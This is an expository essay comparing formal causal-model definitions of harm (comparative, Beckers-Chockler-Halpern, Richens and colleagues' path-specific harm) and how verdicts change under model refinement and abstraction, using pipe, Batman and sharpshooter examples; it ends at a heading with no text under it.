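# Do Judgments of Harm Survive a More Detailed Causal Model?

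## Causal models, three definitions of harm, and how a coarse model relates to a fine one

Harm is a basic notion in ethics, medicine and law. Doctors promise to do none, John Stuart Mill based his defence of liberty on it, and a claimant in a negligence suit has to prove that she suffered it. Most philosophers start from the idea that an event harms a person if she would have been better off without it, but this idea faces persistent counterexamples, and some writers have despaired of the concept. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) quotes on its opening page the philosopher Ben Bradley, who called harm a "Frankensteinian jumble" and wanted to replace it with better-behaved notions.

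Beckers, Chockler and Halpern answer him with a formal definition of harm, and Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022) offer another in *Counterfactual harm*. Both define harm inside a causal model, which is a set of variables together with equations that fix how each variable depends on the others. A verdict of harm therefore holds relative to a model, and someone has to choose the model's variables, the values each can take, and the baseline to compare the person's outcome with. Two people can describe the same events accurately but in different detail and reach opposite verdicts. So it matters under what conditions a verdict from a coarse model still holds in a finer model of the same situation, is overturned, or no longer has a clear meaning.

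### Two pipes and a neighbour

Pipes A and B empty into a stream. Each discharges either 0 units or 1 unit of a pollutant on a given day. A neighbour drinks from the stream, and she falls ill if the day's total is 2; a total of 0 or 1 does nothing to her. Today both pipes discharge and she falls ill. (The pipes are an invented example, and the calculations about them come from no published source.)

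Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, sets out the usual machinery for such a story. A causal model has background variables, which the literature calls exogenous and which take their values from outside the model, and endogenous variables, whose values follow from the equations. For the stream, the background variables are the decisions of the two operators. Let A and B stand for the units that leave each pipe, each equal to its operator's decision, and let S be 1 if the neighbour is sick and 0 if she is well. The equation for S is then:

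S = 1 if A + B = 2, and S = 0 otherwise.

The model also lists the values each variable can take, here 0 and 1 for all three. This list determines which alternatives anyone can consider later.

A context is one setting of the background variables. Today's context is (1, 1), since both operators decide to discharge. The equations contain no loops, so the context determines that A = 1, B = 1, and S = 1.

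An intervention replaces a variable's equation with a constant and leaves the other equations unchanged. The formula [A ← 0] S = 0 means that the neighbour would have been well if someone had shut pipe A. It is true in context (1, 1), because A drops to 0 and B stays at 1, so the total is 1 and she is well. An intervention affects only variables downstream of the one it sets, so a doctor who cures the neighbour sets S to 0 without changing either pipe.

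Under the oldest test of causation, an event is a but-for cause of an outcome if intervening to change the event, with nothing else held fixed, would change the outcome. Pipe A's discharge is a but-for cause of the illness, and by symmetry so is pipe B's. Halpern's forest-fire example has the same structure. The forest burns only if lightning strikes and an arsonist also drops a match, so both events are causes.

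### Actual causes

Courts use the but-for test, which misses a cause when a backup would have produced the same outcome. Suppose one unit is now enough to make the neighbour ill, and pipe B is a standby that opens only when pipe A is shut, so B = 1 − A. Pipe A discharges, pipe B stays closed, and she falls ill. Had pipe A been shut, pipe B would have opened and she would still have fallen ill. Her illness therefore does not depend on pipe A under the but-for test, although all the pollutant in her came from pipe A.

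An actual cause is an event that caused a particular outcome, and Halpern's 2015 definition is meant to identify actual causes even here. It lets the investigator hold other variables at their actual values before asking the but-for question. To define harm, Beckers and colleagues need a contrastive version, which gives three conditions for saying that X = x *rather than* X = x′ causes φ *rather than* φ′. Here X is one or more variables, φ and φ′ are statements about what happens, and (M, u) ⊨ φ means that φ is true in model M and context u.

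- AC1: (M, u) ⊨ X = x and φ. The cause and the effect both actually happened.
- AC2: there is a set of variables W, with actual values w in (M, u), such that (M, u) ⊨ [X ← x′, W ← w] φ′, where φ′ rules out φ. In words, if X had been x′ while the variables in W kept the values they really had, φ′ would have happened instead.
- AC3: X is minimal. No smaller selection of the variables in X would already satisfy the other conditions.

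The set W, together with its values, is the witness. When W is empty, AC2 is the but-for test, so every single-variable but-for cause is an actual cause. This covers the pipes as first described. In the standby arrangement, the witness is B = 0. If we hold pipe B closed, as it actually was, and shut pipe A, nothing enters the stream and the neighbour is well, so pipe A's discharge is an actual cause of her illness after all.

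The original definition, which Halpern published with Judea Pearl in 2001, allowed W to take values it never had. As a result, it gave the wrong answer in a case where A loads a gun for B, who doesn't fire it, and a prisoner dies because C loads and fires another gun. It wrongly counted A's loading as a cause of the death. The 2015 definition restricts W to its actual values, so A's loading is not a cause, because it makes no difference when B doesn't fire. Halpern writes that he knows of no convincing way to argue that any definition is the right one, and that the most he can show is that his is useful.

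AC3 affects what counts as a cause. Suppose that one unit is enough to make her ill and that both pipes discharge independently, with no standby. Shutting pipe A alone changes nothing, and no witness helps, since a witness can only hold pipe B at its actual value, 1. Only shutting both pipes keeps her well, so the pair "A = 1 and B = 1" is the cause, and each discharge is what Halpern calls part of a cause. He remarks that the things people ordinarily call causes often turn out to be such parts. When illness takes 2 units, each discharge is a cause by itself, so AC3 rules out the pair.

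### Three definitions of harm

To define harm in terms of causation, a model also needs a measure of how well off the person is. Beckers and colleagues add a single outcome variable O and give each of its values a utility between 0 and 1. In the neighbour example, O is S, with utility 1 for being well and 0 for being sick.

The counterfactual comparative account is the most widely accepted definition of harm, and Richens and colleagues build on it. Under this account, an event harms a person if she would have been better off, on balance, had it not occurred. In the notation of causal models, X = x harms her if X = x and O = o actually hold, if some alternative x′ would have led to an outcome o′, and if U(o) < U(o′), where U is her utility. The definition holds no other variables fixed and uses no baseline except the alternative itself. Pipe A harms the neighbour, since shutting it would have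 raised her utility from 0 to 1. Beckers and colleagues chose the phrase "some alternative" when they translated the account. Other philosophers compare only with the closest alternative, but the two versions agree here because pipe A has just two settings.

Beckers and colleagues put actual causation where the comparative account has but-for dependence, and they add a default utility d, the level below which an outcome can count as harm at all. X = x harms the person if there is an alternative x′ for which two conditions hold:

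- H1: U(o) < d. The actual outcome o is worse than the default.
- H2: there is an outcome o′ such that X = x rather than x′ causes O = o rather than O = o′, and U(o) < U(o′).

The harm is strict if a further condition holds:

- H3: U(o) ≤ U(o″), where o″ is the outcome that would really have followed from x′, with nothing frozen.

If the neighbour's default is being well, then d = 1. Pipe A strictly harms her because her actual utility of 0 is below this default, the pipe's discharge causes her to be sick rather than well, and shutting the pipe would not have left her worse off.

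In other cases, the choice of default determines whether there is harm. Batman thinks of giving Robin a set of golf clubs and decides to keep them. Robin would have been better off with the clubs, so on the comparative account Batman harms him, which sounds wrong. If Robin's default is life without the clubs, H1 fails and Batman does not harm him. But if Robin is Batman's caddy and Batman has bought him new clubs at the start of every season for years, the default plausibly includes them, and Batman does harm him. Beckers and colleagues give no rule for choosing the default d and expect reasonable people to disagree about it. They count this as a strength because it makes the disagreement explicit. Two people can therefore agree on every equation and still disagree about whether Batman harmed Robin.

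Richens and colleagues wrote for algorithms that have to choose between actions, so they wanted a quantity instead of a yes or no. They compare the action a with a default action ā, such as giving a placebo or following the clinical guideline. With c for the circumstances that the action does not affect, and y for the outcome that occurred, the harm is

h(a, c, y) = Σ P(Y(ā) = y′ | a, c, y) · max{0, U(ā, c, y′) − U(a, c, y)},

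where the sum runs over the outcomes y′ that the default action might have produced, and P is the probability that it would have produced each, given what is known to have happened. The expression max{0, …} keeps the cases in which the person lost utility and throws away those in which she gained; a mirror-image formula measures benefit.

In the pipe example, let the default be to keep pipe A shut. Given that pipe B discharged, shutting A would certainly have left the neighbour well, so the sum has a single non-zero term and the harm is 1. An operator who does not yet know what pipe B will do can still calculate the expected harm. If B discharges with probability 0.3, then in 30% of cases discharging from A makes her ill when shutting it would have kept her well, so the expected harm is 0.3. Richens and colleagues prove that expected benefit minus expected harm equals the difference in expected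 utility between the action and the default. Here the expected benefit is 0, and her expected utility falls from 1 under the default to 0.7 if A discharges.

Measuring harm against a default action can give a different verdict from measuring it against a default utility. Beckers and colleagues imagine a doctor who prescribes the standard drug to a patient, who then has a rare allergic reaction far worse than the original complaint. The doctor took the default action, so the formula gives zero harm, although he plainly harmed the patient. The same happens at the stream if a permit makes discharging the default for pipe A. The formula then gives 0 with the neighbour in bed, while under H1 and H2 she has still suffered harm. Richens and colleagues object that the rival definition sometimes classifies harmless actions as harmful, and that nobody could compute it for a case with continuous doses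 and outcomes, such as their own study of drug dosing. Beckers and colleagues concede that deciding harm is computationally hard in general, but they expect the models that matter to have few variables.

Under all three definitions, there is harm in the pipes example as first described. The earlier standby case and a more severe version of it show where the definitions differ. In the more severe version, a total of 1 unit makes the neighbour mildly ill (utility 0.5), a total of 2 makes her gravely ill (utility 0), and pipe B releases 2 units if it opens. Pipe A discharges 1 unit, pipe B stays closed, and she is mildly ill. In every row, the event is pipe A's discharge, the default utility is 1, and the default action is to keep A shut.

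| Arrangement | Comparative account | H1 and H2 | H3 as well | Harm against the default action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illness needs both pipes | harm | harm | strict harm | 1 |
| B is a standby | no harm | harm | strict harm | 0 |
| B is a stronger standby | no harm | harm | not strict | 0 |

The comparative account and the formula both fail when there is a standby, because they let pipe B open when A shuts. Under H2, the investigator holds B closed. A more general version of Richens and colleagues' formula follows an action's effects along selected paths only, and it can give a harm of 1 by leaving out the path through pipe B. Beckers and colleagues object that this lets the modeller choose the answer by choosing the paths. In the last row, pipe A's discharge causes the neighbour to be mildly ill instead of well, with B = 0 as witness, but shutting A would actually have left her gravely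 ill, so H3 fails. The operator has harmed her, but can fairly cite the worse alternative in defence.

### When two models describe the same situation

The stream can also be modelled more coarsely. An inspector with one meter below both outfalls records the total, T, which can be 0, 1 or 2, and whether the neighbour is sick, S. Her model has a single equation of interest: S = 1 if T = 2, and S = 0 otherwise. Her model and the operators' model both seem right, and we need to explain what makes them models of the same thing.

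Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues (2017), in *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models*, gave the definition that later work builds on. Let τ be a function that maps every state of the fine model to a state of the coarse one; for the stream, τ(A, B, S) = (A + B, S). Let ω be a function that maps fine interventions to coarse ones. The coarse model is an *exact transformation* of the fine model if intervening in the fine model and then applying τ always gives the same probabilities as making the matching coarse intervention directly. *Products, Abstractions and Inclusions of Causal Spaces* (2024), which uses a different mathematical framework, states this requirement as "interventions and transformations commute". Rubenstein and colleagues also require that ω map at least one fine intervention to every coarse one, and that it preserve order, so that if one fine intervention only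 adds a step to another, the same is true of the coarse interventions they map to.

Beckers and Halpern (2018), in *Abstracting Causal Models*, argue that this definition is too permissive. They take two models with nothing in common, put all the probability on one context in each, allow only the empty intervention (doing nothing), and show that each model is then an exact transformation of the other. They tighten the definition by requiring the two routes to agree in every context, whatever the probabilities, and by having τ determine ω, which the modeller could previously choose freely. Anyone interested in harm should want agreement in every context, because judging harm means comparing what happened to a person with what would have happened to that same person on that same occasion. Rubenstein and colleagues say in their closing discussion that they have not dealt with counterfactual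 reasoning.

The function τ determines ω as follows. Take a fine intervention i, collect all the fine states compatible with it, and apply τ to each. If the result is exactly the set of coarse states compatible with some coarse intervention, that coarse intervention is ω(i). If no coarse intervention fits, ω(i) does not exist. Write F(u, i) for the state that the fine model reaches in context u after intervention i, C for the same thing in the coarse model, and τ′ for a function that translates contexts. The commuting condition is

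τ(F(u, i)) = C(τ′(u), ω(i))

for every context u and every allowed intervention i. Beckers and Halpern call a coarse model that meets it an abstraction of the fine one, provided also that every coarse state and every coarse context has something fine behind it.

In the stream example, setting A to 0 and B to 1 in context (1, 1) gives a total of 1 and a healthy neighbour in the fine model, which τ maps to T = 1, S = 0. The matching coarse intervention, T ← 1, gives the same result under the inspector's equation. Setting A to 1 and B to 0 also corresponds to T ← 1 and also leaves the neighbour well. The two models agree in every context for the remaining joint settings of the pipes, for setting S directly, and for no intervention.

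Shutting pipe A while leaving pipe B to its operator has no counterpart in the coarse model. The fine states compatible with A = 0 have totals of 0 or 1. The inspector can set T to one value or leave it free to take all three, and neither gives the set {0, 1}. So ω does not exist for this intervention, and the commuting condition does not constrain it. Beckers and Halpern describe the same problem in a model of 99 voters whom the coarse model sorts into three blocs, where they see no coarse intervention that corresponds to changing one person's vote. This is a serious gap for harm. The natural question about the stream is whether pipe A harmed the neighbour, and the answer depends on what happens when pipe A alone is shut. That question cannot be asked in the inspector's model, even though the model is a good abstraction.

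The check's success also depended on a unit from either pipe having the same effect on the neighbour. Pipe A alone and pipe B alone are the two realisers of a total of 1, meaning the fine states that count as that coarse state. If pipe B carried something stronger, so that its unit alone made her ill and pipe A's unit did nothing, then T ← 1 would have to leave her both well and sick in the same context. No equation for S in terms of T could give both results, so the total would not be an abstraction of the two pipes.

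In most practical cases the abstraction is also *constructive*, meaning that each coarse variable summarises its own separate group of fine variables and every intervention on the coarse variables has a fine counterpart. The inspector's model is constructive, with T summarising A and B, and S summarising itself. Beckers and Halpern conjecture that, up to some technical conditions, the requirement about interventions implies the requirement of separate groups. John Wentworth doubts this in a commentary called *Definitions of Causal Abstraction*. His initial counterexample, a fluid made of colliding particles, turned out in the discussion under the post not to be an abstraction in the required sense. A replacement built from scrambled variables may work, but nobody there confirmed it.

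The definition of a constructive abstraction also allows the coarse model to drop some fine variables, and the commuting condition covers interventions on them. Suppose the fine model includes a gauge that displays the total and affects nothing, and somebody sets the gauge by hand. The compatible fine states still include every combination of pipes and health, so τ maps them onto all the coarse states, and the matching coarse intervention is to do nothing. The condition therefore requires that setting the gauge change nothing the inspector records, in any context, whether it is done alone or with another intervention. The gauge meets this requirement because it affects nothing.

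Now let K be the amount of pollutant that reaches the neighbour's tap, with K = A + B and with S = 1 if K = 2, and let the coarse model omit K. Setting K to 0, say by fitting a filter, again corresponds to doing nothing in the coarse model. But the filter keeps the neighbour well, while doing nothing leaves her sick, so the condition fails. A constructive abstraction can therefore leave out a side effect but not an intermediate step. Beckers and Halpern meet a similar failure with a falling object, which they describe finely by its mass, height and velocity and coarsely by its kinetic and potential energy. Fixing only the mass corresponds to doing nothing at the coarse level, because suitable heights and velocities can still produce any pair of energies. Yet changing the mass changes both energies, so they disallow that intervention.

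Anyone who wants to drop K can use the same remedy. Rubenstein and colleagues prove that a transformation is exact if it drops only variables that nobody intervenes on, or only variables that affect nothing, but they warn that it can stop being exact once the modeller allows more interventions. AC2 often uses such interventions, because holding a variable at its actual value is an intervention on it. A model without K can therefore be right about every intervention on the pipes and the neighbour but omit the interventions on K that a finding of actual causation, and so of harm under H2, may depend on.

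### Ways of making a model finer

A refinement is a more detailed model of the same situation. Each definition of harm depends on the alternatives to the event, the variables to hold fixed, and the outcomes to compare that the model supplies. Refining the model changes these inputs, which is the basic reason a verdict can change when nobody has changed their mind about the facts. There are five ways to add detail, and they change the inputs differently.

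A larger causal model is a conservative extension of a smaller one if it adds variables but leaves every relation among the old variables unchanged. A model of the plain standby arrangement might include only pipe A and the neighbour. She falls ill whether A is open or shut, and no witness is available, so pipe A does not harm her under H1 or H2. If pipe B is added to the model, pipe A does harm her under both definitions, because B = 0 can now serve as a witness. The comparative account holds nothing fixed, so it gives the same answer in both models, since the larger one is a conservative extension. Under H2, the verdict can reverse more than once as more variables are added.

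She can add alternatives. Suppose the neighbour falls ill whenever the total discharge is 2 units or more, and the model gives pipe A only two settings, 1 unit and 2 units. If pipe B is discharging, the neighbour is ill on either setting, and a discharge of 1 unit from pipe A does not harm her under any of the definitions. If pipe A has a third setting, shut, the same discharge harms her under the comparative account, H1 and H2. It also harms her under the formula of Richens and colleagues once the shut pipe becomes the default action.

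Another way is to split a coarse cause into its realisers. In the inspector's model, a total of 2, rather than 0 or 1, causes the illness and harms the neighbour. The only realiser of that total is the pair A = 1 and B = 1. On the comparative account, the pair harms her too. Under H2 it does not, because illness requires both discharges, so each is already a cause by itself and the pair fails the minimality condition AC3. Each discharge separately harms her instead, even though the coarse model is a constructive abstraction of the detailed one. When the realisers have different effects, as with the stronger pollutant in pipe B, whether a total of 1 harms the neighbour depends on which pipe it came from, which the total leaves unspecified.

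A model of a population can be replaced by a finer model of its members. Suppose a hundred households drink from the stream, and 30 people fall ill whether or not pipe A discharges. A model that records only the number of sick people shows no loss. But the discharge might sicken 10 people who would have been well and, by killing a parasite, spare 10 who would have been sick. A model of individuals then shows that pipe A harmed 10 people and benefited 10 others. The max{0, …} in the formula prevents the gains of one group from offsetting the losses of the other.

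The last way is to divide the outcomes more finely. If "sick" covers both a day's nausea and a month in hospital, the coarse model misses the large difference made by an event that turns the first into the second. New outcomes also bring new utilities, some of which may fall on the other side of the default. They can also make harm and strict harm differ, which Beckers and colleagues point out is possible only when the outcome variable has at least three values. With only "sick" and "well", the operator of pipe A could not have argued that the standby would have made the neighbour sicker.

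## The heart attack and the cannonball: adding the steps between cause and death

A standby pipe that never opens is easy to deal with because an investigator can hold it closed, but a backup that acts too late is harder. Beckers and colleagues take an example from Bradley in which Batman drops dead of a heart attack and, a millisecond later, a flaming cannonball hits his body. The cannonball would have killed him if he had still been alive. Bradley thinks the heart attack obviously harmed Batman, even though Batman would have died anyway without it.

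Writers on causation call this pattern late preemption, in which one process brings about an effect just before a rival process would have. The philosopher David Lewis used cases of preemption to argue that an effect need not depend on its cause, and Beckers and colleagues say that everybody now accepts this. They think theories of harm ran into problems here by repeating a mistake that theories of causation had already corrected.

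### Three variables

Start with a model that contains only the two events and the death. H is 1 if Batman has a heart attack, C is 1 if the cannonball hits him, and D is 1 if he dies. Beckers and colleagues never write out an equation for D at this level, but the story leaves only one:

D = H or C.

Both events happen, so H = C = 1 and D = 1. Let being alive have utility 1, being dead have utility 0, and the default utility be 1.

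On the comparative account, the heart attack did not harm Batman. Setting H to 0 leaves C at 1, so he dies and his utility is 0 either way. The basic formula of Richens and colleagues gives a harm of 0 for the same reason when the default is "no heart attack".

Under the Beckers-Chockler-Halpern definition, H1 holds because Batman's death is worse than the default. H2 fails because the only other variable to hold fixed is C, and its actual value of 1 keeps Batman dead even when H is set to 0. The heart attack is therefore not an actual cause of the death, and neither is the cannonball, by the same reasoning. The pair "H = 1 and C = 1" is a cause, because setting both to 0 saves him and neither event passes the test alone. So the two events together harmed Batman, and the heart attack was only part of a cause.

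No definition that uses only the equations, the context and the utilities could single out the heart attack in this model, because swapping H and C gives the same model back. *Causes and Explanations* (Halpern and Pearl, 2005) discusses the same symmetry in a story by Ned Hall. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock gets there first and shatters it. In a model with just the two throws and the shattering, both throws count as causes, because Halpern and Pearl's older definition does not restrict witnesses to actual values. Applied to Batman, that definition would make the heart attack harmful, but also the cannonball, which hit a corpse.

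### The step that changes the verdict

Beckers and colleagues put two variables between the events and the death. S is 1 if Batman's heart stops, and K is 1 if the cannonball kills him. The equations are

S = H,
K = (not S) and C,
D = S or K.

When H = C = 1, his heart stops (S = 1), the cannonball does not kill him (K = 0), and he is dead (D = 1).

This model is a conservative extension of the one with three variables. Substituting the first two equations into the third gives D = H or ((not H) and C), which has the same value as "H or C" in all four settings of H and C. Intervening on D changes neither H nor C in either model. Every intervention on the old variables therefore has the same effect on them as before, so the comparative verdicts cannot change: neither the heart attack nor the cannonball does harm, but the two together do.

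Under H2, we can now hold the new variable K at its actual value, 0, and set H to 0. Batman's heart then keeps beating, the cannonball does not kill him, and he lives. The heart attack, rather than its absence, is therefore an actual cause of his being dead rather than alive, so it harmed him. The harm is also strict, because he would have been no worse off without the heart attack.

The cannonball still does no harm. The death would depend on it only if S were held at 0, but S was 1. *Causality Without Causal Models* (2025) makes this point about Suzy's rock, and *Tracing Actual Causes with Counterfactual Witness Maps* (2026) uses the same equations and also finds that Billy's throw was not a cause. The pair is no longer a cause, because the heart attack now passes alone and the pair therefore fails the minimality condition AC3. Two of the three verdicts under the Beckers-Chockler-Halpern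 definition have changed, in opposite directions, although every relation among H, C and D is the same.

Of the two new variables, only K changes whether the heart attack counts as harm. Suppose we add only S, so that S = H and D = S or C. Without the heart attack, Batman still dies if we hold C at 1 or S at 1, and the heart attack alone still does no harm. Now suppose we add only K, so that K = (not H) and C, and D = H or K. Without the heart attack, he survives if we hold K at 0, and the heart attack harms him.

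A short argument explains the difference. (The argument and the one-variable calculations come from no published source.) If a variable would have kept its actual value without the heart attack, holding it at that value makes no difference. A useful witness therefore has to include a variable that would have changed. C and a variable for the firing of the cannon don't qualify, since the cannon fires and the cannonball flies regardless. S would have changed from 1 to 0, but holding it at 1 means that Batman's heart has stopped. K would have changed from 0 to 1, and holding it at 0 leaves him alive.

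Halpern and Pearl make a related point about preemption. To argue that one event rather than its rival was the cause, a modeller needs a variable whose value depends on which one it was. They compare this variable to evidence in court, such as the side on which a bullet entered, which shows whose shot killed the victim. This condition is necessary but not sufficient. S, which represents whether Batman's heart stopped beforehand, depends on which event killed him, but adding S alone does not change the verdict.

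The verdict also depends on the equation for K. Suppose the cannonball had struck at the instant of the heart attack and would have been fatal regardless. Then K = C, while S = H and D = S or K as before. This is also a conservative extension of the three-variable model, because D still reduces to "H or C". But K is now 1, and holding it there keeps Batman dead, so the heart attack alone is not a cause and only the pair harms him. The two stories share one coarse model but have opposite verdicts under H2, so the coarse model does not determine the verdict. In *Actual causation and the art of modeling*, Halpern and Hitchcock (2011) add variables to the rock story because the simple model does not distinguish simultaneous hits from one rock arriving first.

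### What adding K commits the modeller to

The witness for the heart attack is a strange situation in which Batman is alive and a flaming cannonball hits him but does not kill him. In *Appropriate Causal Models and the Stability of Causation*, Halpern (2014) says that adding a variable commits the modeller to being able to intervene on it. He discusses a lamp that lights through one of two routes, depending on a switch, and adds a variable for each route. Setting a route to "off" although its battery and switch are in place might correspond to a faulty connection. For Batman, setting K to 0 might correspond to armour that stops the ball, as the filter stopped the pollutant at the neighbour's tap. If K is only shorthand for "his heart had not stopped and the cannonball hit him", nobody can set it separately, so the heart attack no longer has this witness.

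Some readers will suspect that K builds in the answer, since it records whether the cannonball killed Batman. Halpern and Pearl consider a blunter version of this for the bottle, with separate outcomes for "shattered by Suzy's rock" and "shattered by Billy's". They say it "borders on cheating", because the modeller must know the cause to assign the outcome. Even this device would not produce harm in Batman's case. Suppose D has three values: alive, dead from the heart attack, and dead from the cannonball. The heart attack is then a but-for cause of the particular death Batman died. But both deaths have utility 0, and no witness leads to his being alive, so H2 still fails.

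A variable defined without mentioning killing can replace K. Halpern and Pearl's variable for Billy's rock is 1 if the rock hits the bottle while the bottle is intact. The equivalent for Batman is 1 if the cannonball hits him while he is alive. This variable has the same equation as K, and a pathologist could check its value without any theory of causation.

### Choosing paths and choosing variables

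Richens and colleagues define path-specific harm, a version of their formula that follows only selected paths. The modeller draws an arrow from one variable to another whenever the second variable's equation uses the first, then chooses which arrows to keep. She sets the action to its default and recalculates the other variables in order, but along each excluded arrow she passes on the value that the earlier variable actually had. She then compares the person's utility in the result with their actual utility and counts only losses, as in the basic formula.

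In their example, Alice steals Bob's golf clubs, and Eve would have stolen them a moment later if Alice had not. Without any exclusions, the harm is 0 because Bob loses his clubs either way. If the modeller excludes the arrow from Alice's choice to Eve's, Eve still does not steal the clubs, as in the actual case. Setting Alice's choice to "does not rob" then leaves Bob with his clubs, so the harm is 1.

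In the Batman model with S and K, the arrow to exclude runs from S to K. K is then computed from the actual value S = 1, so K = 0. With H set to 0, Batman's heart keeps beating, and the harm is 1. Excluding the arrow from S to D instead gives a harm of 0, because D is then computed as if his heart had stopped. *Causality Without Causal Models* describes holding variables off a path at their actual values as a way to model causation along the path. Here, excluding the arrow from S to K has the same effect as holding K at 0.

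Path-specific harm therefore needs K, just as H2 does. In the three-variable model the only arrows run from H to D and from C to D, and Batman dies whichever of them are selected. The table gives the verdicts on the heart attack alone, using the largest harm over all choices of paths.

| Variables in the model | Comparative account | H1 and H2 | Largest path-specific harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| H, C, D | no harm | no harm | 0 |
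| with S added | no harm | no harm | 0 |
| with K added | no harm | harm | 1 |
| with S and K added | no harm | harm | 1 |

Beckers and colleagues accept that suitable paths give the right answer in cases of late preemption, but they want a principled way to choose the paths before anyone relies on them. Richens and colleagues reply that researchers on treatment effects already make such choices. To ask for the direct effect of a drug, an investigator has to specify a baseline treatment and a set of paths, which the definition of a treatment effect doesn't supply. Richens and colleagues regard "did this harm him?" as ambiguous until somebody specifies the path.

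They support this with two stories that have identical equations. In one, Alice steals $1 from Bob before Eve can steal $2, and Eve gives up. In the other, Eve is about to torture Bob to death, and Alice, too far away to stop her, shoots him so that he dies painlessly. Most people think Alice harmed Bob in the robbery, and some philosophers think she did not harm him in the shooting. Richens and colleagues exclude the effect on Eve in the robbery and get a harm of 1. They include it in the shooting, arguing that Alice fired because of that effect, and get 0. With the uninjured Bob as the default, the Beckers-Chockler-Halpern definition gives harm but not strict harm in both stories. To get different results, its users would have to lower the default for a man about to be tortured to death.

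These reasons for choosing a path do not apply well to the heart attack. A heart attack has no purpose, so we cannot ask whether it happened for the sake of its effect on the cannonball. Richens and colleagues also suggest excluding paths that run through other agents' decisions, but the arrow from S to K does not run through anyone's decision, so the suggestion, taken literally, excludes nothing and the harm is 0. A modeller who excludes the arrow anyway seems to do so because she already believes the heart attack was harmful. Beckers and colleagues have the stronger argument on this case.

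Richens and colleagues give their own counterexample to allowing any witness. A soldier is drowning, and his officer has a duty to help if he can. One enemy sharpshooter will shoot the soldier if the officer attempts a rescue, and another will shoot him if the officer doesn't. The officer doesn't try, and the second sharpshooter kills the soldier. If we hold fixed the fact that the first sharpshooter did not fire and suppose that the officer attempts the rescue, the soldier lives. So under H2 the officer harmed the soldier, although no rescue could have succeeded. Richens and colleagues think the officer only failed to benefit him.

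Richens and colleagues' equations have a gap like the one in the three-variable Batman model. The soldier dies whenever nobody rescues him, whether or not anyone shoots, so under H2 the second sharpshooter did *not* harm him, though they assume he did. Adding a variable that is 1 if the soldier drowns, and was actually 0, fixes this. If we hold it at 0 and stop the shot, the soldier lives. The verdict on the officer doesn't change, so their objection still stands.

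The objection also applies to the Batman case, which they do not discuss. Let N be 1 if the officer makes no attempt, and let F be 1 if the first sharpshooter fires. Then F = not N. The second sharpshooter fires exactly when N = 1, so the soldier dies if N or F is 1. In the Batman model with K alone, if the cannonball is on its way, K = not H, and Batman dies if H or K is 1. These are the same equations with different letters. Anyone who thinks that the heart attack harmed Batman but the officer did not harm the soldier must therefore appeal to something outside the equations, such as the difference between an omission and a bodily event. Path-specific harm can give both of these verdicts, because the modeller may choose different paths in the two cases. H2 must give the same answer in both cases, as long as death falls below the default in both.

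A version of Beckers and colleagues' complaint also applies to them. Someone who wants to clear the heart attack can stop at H, C and D, and someone who wants to blame it can add K. Beckers (2021), in *Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation*, recalls that Halpern and Pearl showed how verdicts under their definitions change when a modeller adds variables. Halpern considers whether further additions can reverse a verdict repeatedly. He grants that the choice of variables is somewhat subjective and that the existing rules of thumb are not definitive. Beckers and colleagues answer that people can't have this argument until someone has made the causal structure explicit.

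Still, the choice of variables is less free than the choice of paths, because the facts at least partly constrain it. The cannonball either arrived after Batman's heart stopped or it did not, and a model without K cannot represent which. This is a reason to add K that does not involve harm, though it does not by itself make the larger model the right one. No similar fact about the cannonball favours excluding the arrow from S to K. A modeller who uses path-specific harm also has to choose both the variables and the paths.

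### A millisecond of life

Beckers and colleagues mention that time-stamped variables, which record whether Batman is dead at each moment, would also capture the difference between the two threats. Halpern and Pearl work out such a model for the bottle, partly to answer the charge that they "programmed the desired answer" by adding variables for which rock hit. For Batman, let D₁ be 1 if he is dead at the first instant, when the heart attack strikes, and D₂ be 1 if he is dead a millisecond later. L is 1 if the cannonball hits him while he is still alive. The equations are

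D₁ = H,
L = C and (not D₁),
D₂ = D₁ or L.

This is the model with S and K under different variable names, but the equations now follow from two rules that apply at every instant and to every threat: a threat can kill only someone who is alive, and someone who is dead stays dead. A modeller could write down these rules without any view about what killed Batman, which answers most of the charge.

If the outcome that matters is D₂ alone, the verdicts are the ones in the last row of the table. The comparative verdict changes only if the outcome records both instants. So let the outcome variable O be the pair (D₁, D₂). In fact Batman is dead at both instants. Without the heart attack, he would have been alive at the first and dead at the second. Suppose that he otherwise had forty years to live, and that utility is proportional to the time he has left. Forty years is about 1.26 trillion milliseconds,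 so one millisecond is worth about 8 × 10⁻¹³ on a scale where the forty years are worth 1. (The figures are invented for illustration.)

On the comparative account the heart attack now harmed Batman, since he would have been better off by 8 × 10⁻¹³ without it. This does not conflict with the earlier proof that the account's verdicts carry over to any conservative extension, because the outcome has changed. But hardly anyone who shares Bradley's intuition would accept the reason for this verdict. The heart attack seems bad because it killed a man with decades ahead of him, whereas the comparative account counts only one millisecond of lost life. Beckers and colleagues use the same pattern for a military drone that bombs a refugee camp just before rebels would have killed everyone in it. The comparative harm to each refugee would be the time between the bombing and the rebels' attack, whether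 an hour or a day.

Under H2 the answer is "harm" even if the modeller leaves L out, because losing a millisecond already counts. The death is then compared with one more millisecond of life, whereas if the modeller includes L and holds it at 0, it is compared with forty years. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern also measure how much harm occurred. As Richens and colleagues describe it, this measure is the largest loss over all alternatives and witnesses, capped by the default. It gives 8 × 10⁻¹³ without L and 1 with it. Path-specific harm gives the same two numbers, depending on whether the modeller excludes the arrow from D₁ to L.

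Both measures give odd results as the time between the heart attack and the cannonball shrinks. The comparative harm falls smoothly to zero. The measure based on witnesses stays at forty years however short that time is, but when the two strike together, only the pair is a cause, so the heart attack alone counts as no harm.

Time stamps also help the comparative account only if the person's utility depends on the interval they reveal. Halpern and Pearl point out that Suzy's throw can cause things that it neither hastened nor delayed. For example, it causes Joe to be unable to drink his favourite chocolate cocktail from that bottle on Tuesday night, though the same would have happened at the same time and in the same way if Suzy had not thrown. Suppose Batman cares only about having dinner with Robin that evening. He misses it with or without the heart attack, so on the comparative account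 he has lost nothing, however finely the model divides the time. With L held at 0, he would have had dinner with Robin if not for the heart attack, so under H1 and H2 the heart attack still harmed him.

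## The bodyguard and the poison: a verdict that flips as variables are added

Adding one variable changed the verdict on Batman's heart attack from no harm to harm. If further variables could keep reversing it, an investigator who kept adding detail would never reach a reliable verdict. Whether this can happen depends on the definition of actual cause. Under the definition that Halpern and Judea Pearl published in 2005, the verdict on a single event can switch between harm and no harm indefinitely. Under the 2015 definition, on which Beckers and colleagues base their account of harm, it can switch only once, from no harm to harm.

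### An antidote with no poison

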